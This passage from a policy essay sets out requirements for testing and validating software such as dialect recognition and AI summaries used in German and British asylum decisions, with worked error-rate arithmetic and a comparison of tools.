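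The office should publish its pass mark before testing a tool. If BAMF set the mark at 70 percent after learning that DIAS recognises Persian and Dari 73 percent of the time, DIAS could not have failed. The British code also calls for a plain-language statement of the method's strengths and limits, at most two pages long, which an official or a lawyer could read before a hearing.

### 3. The test resembles real use

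A laboratory that examines smudged, partial fingerprints can't rely on error rates from clean ones. Similarly, tests of a dialect program should include young applicants who have moved between countries, people from border regions and people whose first language is Kurdish. Participants should describe a picture over an office telephone, as applicants do.

BAMF says it uses DIAS only on people whose dialect its models cover, and usually not on people who lisp or stutter. Verfassungsblog points out that if officials knew an applicant's dialect beforehand, they wouldn't need the software. Tests of the software must therefore include people whose dialects its models don't cover.

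Morrison and colleagues add that the test must not include anyone whose voice is in the training data, because that would make the results too optimistic.

### 4. Every group has its own pair of error rates

If a program wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 truthful applicants, its false alarm rate is 5 percent. But if 50 of the 1,000 are Yemenis and the program flags 20 of them, the rate is 40 percent for Yemenis and about 3 percent for everyone else. If the program detects 90 percent of false claims in every group, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 18 when calculated from the overall false alarm rate, but only 2.25 for a Yemeni.

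To measure the detection rate, testers could record Jordanians and Lebanese who say they are Syrian, and ask some of them to imitate a Syrian accent. Without such recordings, nobody can say how strongly a result of "Syrian" supports an applicant's claim.

### 5. The tool can answer "cannot tell"

Under the 2004 guidelines, human analysts should say when language can't settle a question, and software needs a rule for doing the same. For instance, the program could withhold a result when the recording fails a quality check or when the two highest scores are close, such as 45 percent for Levantine Arabic and 40 percent for Iraqi Arabic.

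An office must also avoid counting inconclusive answers as correct when it calculates a tool's error rate. PCAST gives the example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive results and ten wrong ones in 1,000 tests. Dividing ten by 1,000 gives an error rate of 1 percent, although every conclusive result was wrong.

This affects BAMF's name software, which gave no clear answer for 49 percent of applicants in early 2023. If we again assume that 7 percent of claims were false and the software contradicted all of them, it would have contradicted about 22 percent of all truthful applicants, but about 45 percent of the truthful applicants who got a clear answer.

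### 6. The probabilities are calibrated

Morrison and colleagues recommend a measure called the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. Applied to claims about origin, the formula is:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over false claims + average of log₂(1 + LR) over true claims]

LR is the likelihood ratio that the program reports for each test case. A program that always reports an LR of 1 gives no information and has a Cllr of 1. Strong correct answers bring Cllr towards 0, and strong wrong answers raise it sharply.

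A program that correctly classifies 70 percent of true claims and 70 percent of false ones should attach a likelihood ratio of 70 to 30, or about 2.3, to each flag. If it reports that ratio for every flag and the inverse for every other result, its Cllr is 0.88. If it reports 99 and 1/99 instead, its Cllr is 2.0. Both versions are right equally often, but an official who believed the second would do better with no result.

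Morrison and colleagues would not reject a well-calibrated system for being weak, as long as its Cllr is below 1, because several weak results can add up to strong evidence. This reasoning holds only if the results are independent, and Farid's speech and his phone contacts are not independent.

### 7. The office repeats the tests

The British code requires a new validation whenever a change could influence the results. Even a replacement device of the same model may need a check, because its built-in software may differ. After retraining DIAS, BAMF published only a new overall rate for Arabic, but that rate can rise while results for one dialect get worse. If the Home Office replaced GPT-4o in its summary program with another model, the 203 checks it has made would provide little evidence about the new version.

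Speech changes too, so an office should retest even unchanged software at fixed intervals, perhaps every two years, with recordings of people who arrived recently.

### 8. The applicant can see and contest the result

PCAST argues that nobody can judge whether an examiner applied a method properly unless other scientists can review the procedures, results and notes. An applicant needs the recording, all the scores, the software version and the error rates for people with a similar background, in time to respond before the decision. If tests had shown that the software flags 60 of every 100 Afghans who went to school in Iran, Farid's lawyer could use that figure without understanding i-vectors.

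Vendors may object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Under the British code for criminal cases, commercial confidentiality does not override disclosure duties, and a refusal to disclose may prevent a method from being used. An asylum office could put the same condition in its contracts.

### How many people does a test need?

If a tool's true false alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually set the upper limit on p at the value where this chance falls to 5 percent. If a tool raises no false alarms on 300 truthful speakers, solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 gives a limit of about 1 percent. The limit is roughly 3 divided by n.

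| Errors in the test | True error rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | up to 26% |
| 0 of 100 | up to 3% |
| 0 of 300 | up to 1% |
| 0 of 600 | up to 0.5% |
| 13 of 100 | about 8% to 21% |
| 130 of 1,000 | about 11% to 15% |

The German government should say how many recordings its 87 percent recognition rate is based on, as the row with 13 errors in 100 shows. If there were only 100, the true error rate could be 21 percent, enough to account for all the contradictory reports of early 2023, which made up 19 percent. If there were 1,000, it would probably be no higher than about 15 percent.

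A test with 300 speakers may save money, but it would also fail many good tools. A program with a true false alarm rate of 0.5 percent would assess 300 truthful speakers without an error only about 22 percent of the time. With 2,000 speakers, testers could allow up to 12 errors and still show that the rate is below 1 percent, and the same program would pass about four times in five.

These numbers apply to each group separately. DIAS recognises five Arabic groups, Dari and Persian, so a test with 300 truthful speakers from each would need 2,100 people. At €55 per test, this would cost about €116,000, plus the cost of finding and paying the speakers. That is little compared with the roughly €4 million BAMF had spent on the software by 2022. Recording 30 people ten times each would be cheaper but would not count as 300 independent tests, because software that misjudges a speaker once is likely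 to make the same error with that speaker again.

### Should the requirements rise with the use?

PCAST allows police to follow leads from exploratory methods but sets a higher standard for evidence at trial. Morrison and colleagues leave investigative uses out of their recommendations. By analogy, an office could use a barely tested tool to prepare questions and apply the eight requirements only to results it cites in a refusal.

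The analogy is only partly right. Detectives with a weak lead can look for other evidence, such as DNA, which the lead can't alter. An asylum official usually has only the interview, and the machine result can change what the official asks. A tool for preparing questions should therefore meet all eight requirements too, but with a less strict limit on false alarms.

Reasonable limits would be 5 percent for preparing questions and 1 percent for supporting a refusal, both measured as the highest rate compatible with the test. If the tool detects 90 percent of false claims, the limits have these consequences:

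| Use | False alarm rate | Flagged claims that are false, if 5% of all claims are | The same, if 30% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing questions | 5% | 49% | 89% |
| Supporting a refusal | 1% | 83% | 97% |

A suspicion that is wrong about half the time can justify asking a question. At the stricter limit, 83 percent is below the 91 percent required by the k/(k+1) rule if a wrong refusal is ten times as bad as a wrong grant, so the official needs further, independent evidence. The stricter limit should also apply to measures such as an accelerated procedure, which reduce the applicant's time and rights. Other limits are defensible, but an office that uses such a tool should have to state the limits it uses.

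A result that helps the applicant can meet a lower standard, since a wrong grant is usually less serious than a wrong refusal. The office still has to measure both error rates to know how strongly such a result supports the claim. If the software supports the claims of 87 percent of truthful applicants and 5 percent of untruthful ones, a supportive result multiplies the odds that a claim is true by about 17. If it supports the claims of half of untruthful applicants, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.7.

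Officials may also start to treat a missing confirmation as suspicious once confirmations are routine. An office that uses a tool only in applicants' favour should therefore leave unhelpful results out of the file.

### Does calling a result an indication make testing unnecessary?

The German government has replied that DIAS results are only indications. That would be a good argument if officials gave untested indications very little weight, but studies of people who work with software show mixed results.

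Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount contrary information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. In Poland, staff at public employment offices accepted a program's profile of the job seeker in 99.4 percent of cases. This suggests that few staff members acted as a check, though the figure alone doesn't prove excessive trust, since most of the profiles could have been right.

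Experts can also be misled by a tool's output. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, and then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their minds about whether the share was above 25 percent. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgment in the other 38, about 7 percent of all assessments. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgments more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The 7 percent understates the effect of wrong advice, because the 560 assessments include those in which the software was right.

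Prejudice may matter as much as trust in machines. *Human-AI interactions in public sector decision making* reports experiments in which participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But they were more willing to believe a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. A later experiment with 1,345 civil servants did not show this pattern. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. If so, giving BAMF's staff the specific training they lack might help.

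Officials may also use software selectively. Frankel (2026), in an American law review, reports that immigration officials overrode a program's recommendations about detention, or altered the program so that it increasingly recommended detention over release. Human checks make the result harsher in such cases.

The form staff fill in can also affect whether they reject a tool's recommendation. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, Home Office staff who use a tool called IPIC must explain why they reject its recommendation, but not why they accept it. The Home Office replied, in the ICO's *IC-304527-Q0F2*, that staff are encouraged to reject recommendations they think inappropriate and have no targets for either choice. The experiment with 2,784 people suggests that encouragement may not be enough if rejecting takes more work. The Home Office could require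 a reason for both choices.

None of these studies observed asylum officials. BAMF could do so by giving officials copies of old files, some with a correct dialect report, some with a wrong one and some with none, and comparing the questions they would ask and the decisions they would make. If wrong reports changed nothing, the government would have evidence that an indication is harmless, but it would also have to justify paying for the tool.

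### Would strict tests do more harm than good?

Interviewers who don't use software also make mistakes. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) cites research showing that emotions, stereotypes and personal attributes influence immigration officers' decisions. A contributor to Verfassungsblog accepts that there is some argument for using AI to reduce errors in asylum decisions, which have repeatedly proved prone to bias and arbitrariness. A tool with a 10 percent false alarm rate may therefore be better than an official's intuition.

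Only a comparison of decisions made with and without a tool can show whether it improves them. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection that gave some social workers access to an algorithm's risk scores. Among children with a high score of 20 whom workers chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when workers could not see the scores and 0.1 when they could. The scores therefore probably helped workers find the children in most danger, although the researchers expected no significant gain from making workers follow them more closely. An asylum office could run a similar experiment on intermediate outcomes, such as whether interviewers who see a dialect report reach the right conclusion about volunteers whose origins the researchers know.

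Another objection is that strict tests would exclude useful tools, above all for small languages. It would be hard to find 300 people who grew up speaking Reer Hamar, the Somali dialect in KY's case. Researchers disagree about how to validate expert judgment when large tests are impractical. Kirchhuebel, Brown and Foulkes (2023), in *What does method validation look like for forensic voice comparison*, propose an approach centred on testing the competence of each phonetician who compares voices by ear and by acoustic measurement. Their reply to Morrison's criticism, *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* (2023), denies that there is only one acceptable way to show a method is valid.

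A small test is better than none. An analyst who correctly judges all 30 truthful speakers in a test could still have a false alarm rate of almost 10 percent. The report should give that figure. The official could use the analysis to ask questions or to support the applicant, but it would be too weak to support a refusal. Small language communities would then lose little, since a favourable report could still help their members.

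The most practical difficulty is that offices seldom learn where applicants really come from. PCAST insists that error rates can't come from casework for this reason. But testers don't need to know the origin of every applicant, only of enough people who resemble them. They can find such people in two ways:

- **Volunteers with documented childhoods:** Refugees with school records or settled status can describe the picture over the phone. They have less reason to be nervous or to disguise their speech than applicants do.
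- **Applicants whose papers arrive later:** Their recordings come from real cases, but testers must exclude any case that an official settled with the help of the tool's result.

If the two groups give similar error rates, the office can have some confidence in those rates. Otherwise, it should use the worse rate until it knows why they differ.

### How the tools compare

| Requirement | Dialect recognition (DIAS) | Human language analysis | Chip verification | Phone data | AI summaries |
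|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the disputed question | Partly: place of socialisation | Partly: place of socialisation | Yes, for who issued the document | Partly: where the phone and its contacts were | Doesn't establish a fact |
| Independent, published tests | Tested in 2024, unpublished | A few small studies | Public method that others can examine | None published | In-house pilot only |
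| Test resembles real use | Unknown | Partly: old Dutch cases | Yes: the same signature check | None published | Partly: real interviews |
| Both error rates by group | No | No | Not published, but forging a signature is nearly impossible | No | No: overall failure rate only |
| Can answer "cannot tell" | Partly: "other dialect", but only two boxes for officials | Yes | Yes: unreadable chip or missing certificate | Yes | No |
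| Calibrated | Unknown | Unknown | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Repeated tests | Overall Arabic rate after retraining | None published | Needs current certificates | None published | Small sample since April 2026 |
| Applicant can see and contest | Percentages without reasons | Mostly: recording and reasons in Britain | Yes: another reader can repeat the check | Partly: if the official raises it | No |

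Chip verification performs so well because it checks only whether the issuing state vouched for the data. Few other facts about an applicant can be checked this way.

Human language analysis and DIAS both fail on a central point because neither has published error rates for truthful applicants. DIAS would be much easier to test because the same program can process thousands of recordings under identical conditions.

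AI summaries need a different test, one that counts omissions. According to Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), the Home Office confirmed that it had not followed the principles of the government's AI Playbook for its two asylum tools. Its answer referred to the pilots, which ran in 2024. The Playbook dates from February 2025, after the pilots but before the full rollout of either tool. Even if specialists checked 300 summaries and found none that left out a decisive fact, the true rate of such omissions could be up to 1 percent, or 700 of 70,000 summaries.
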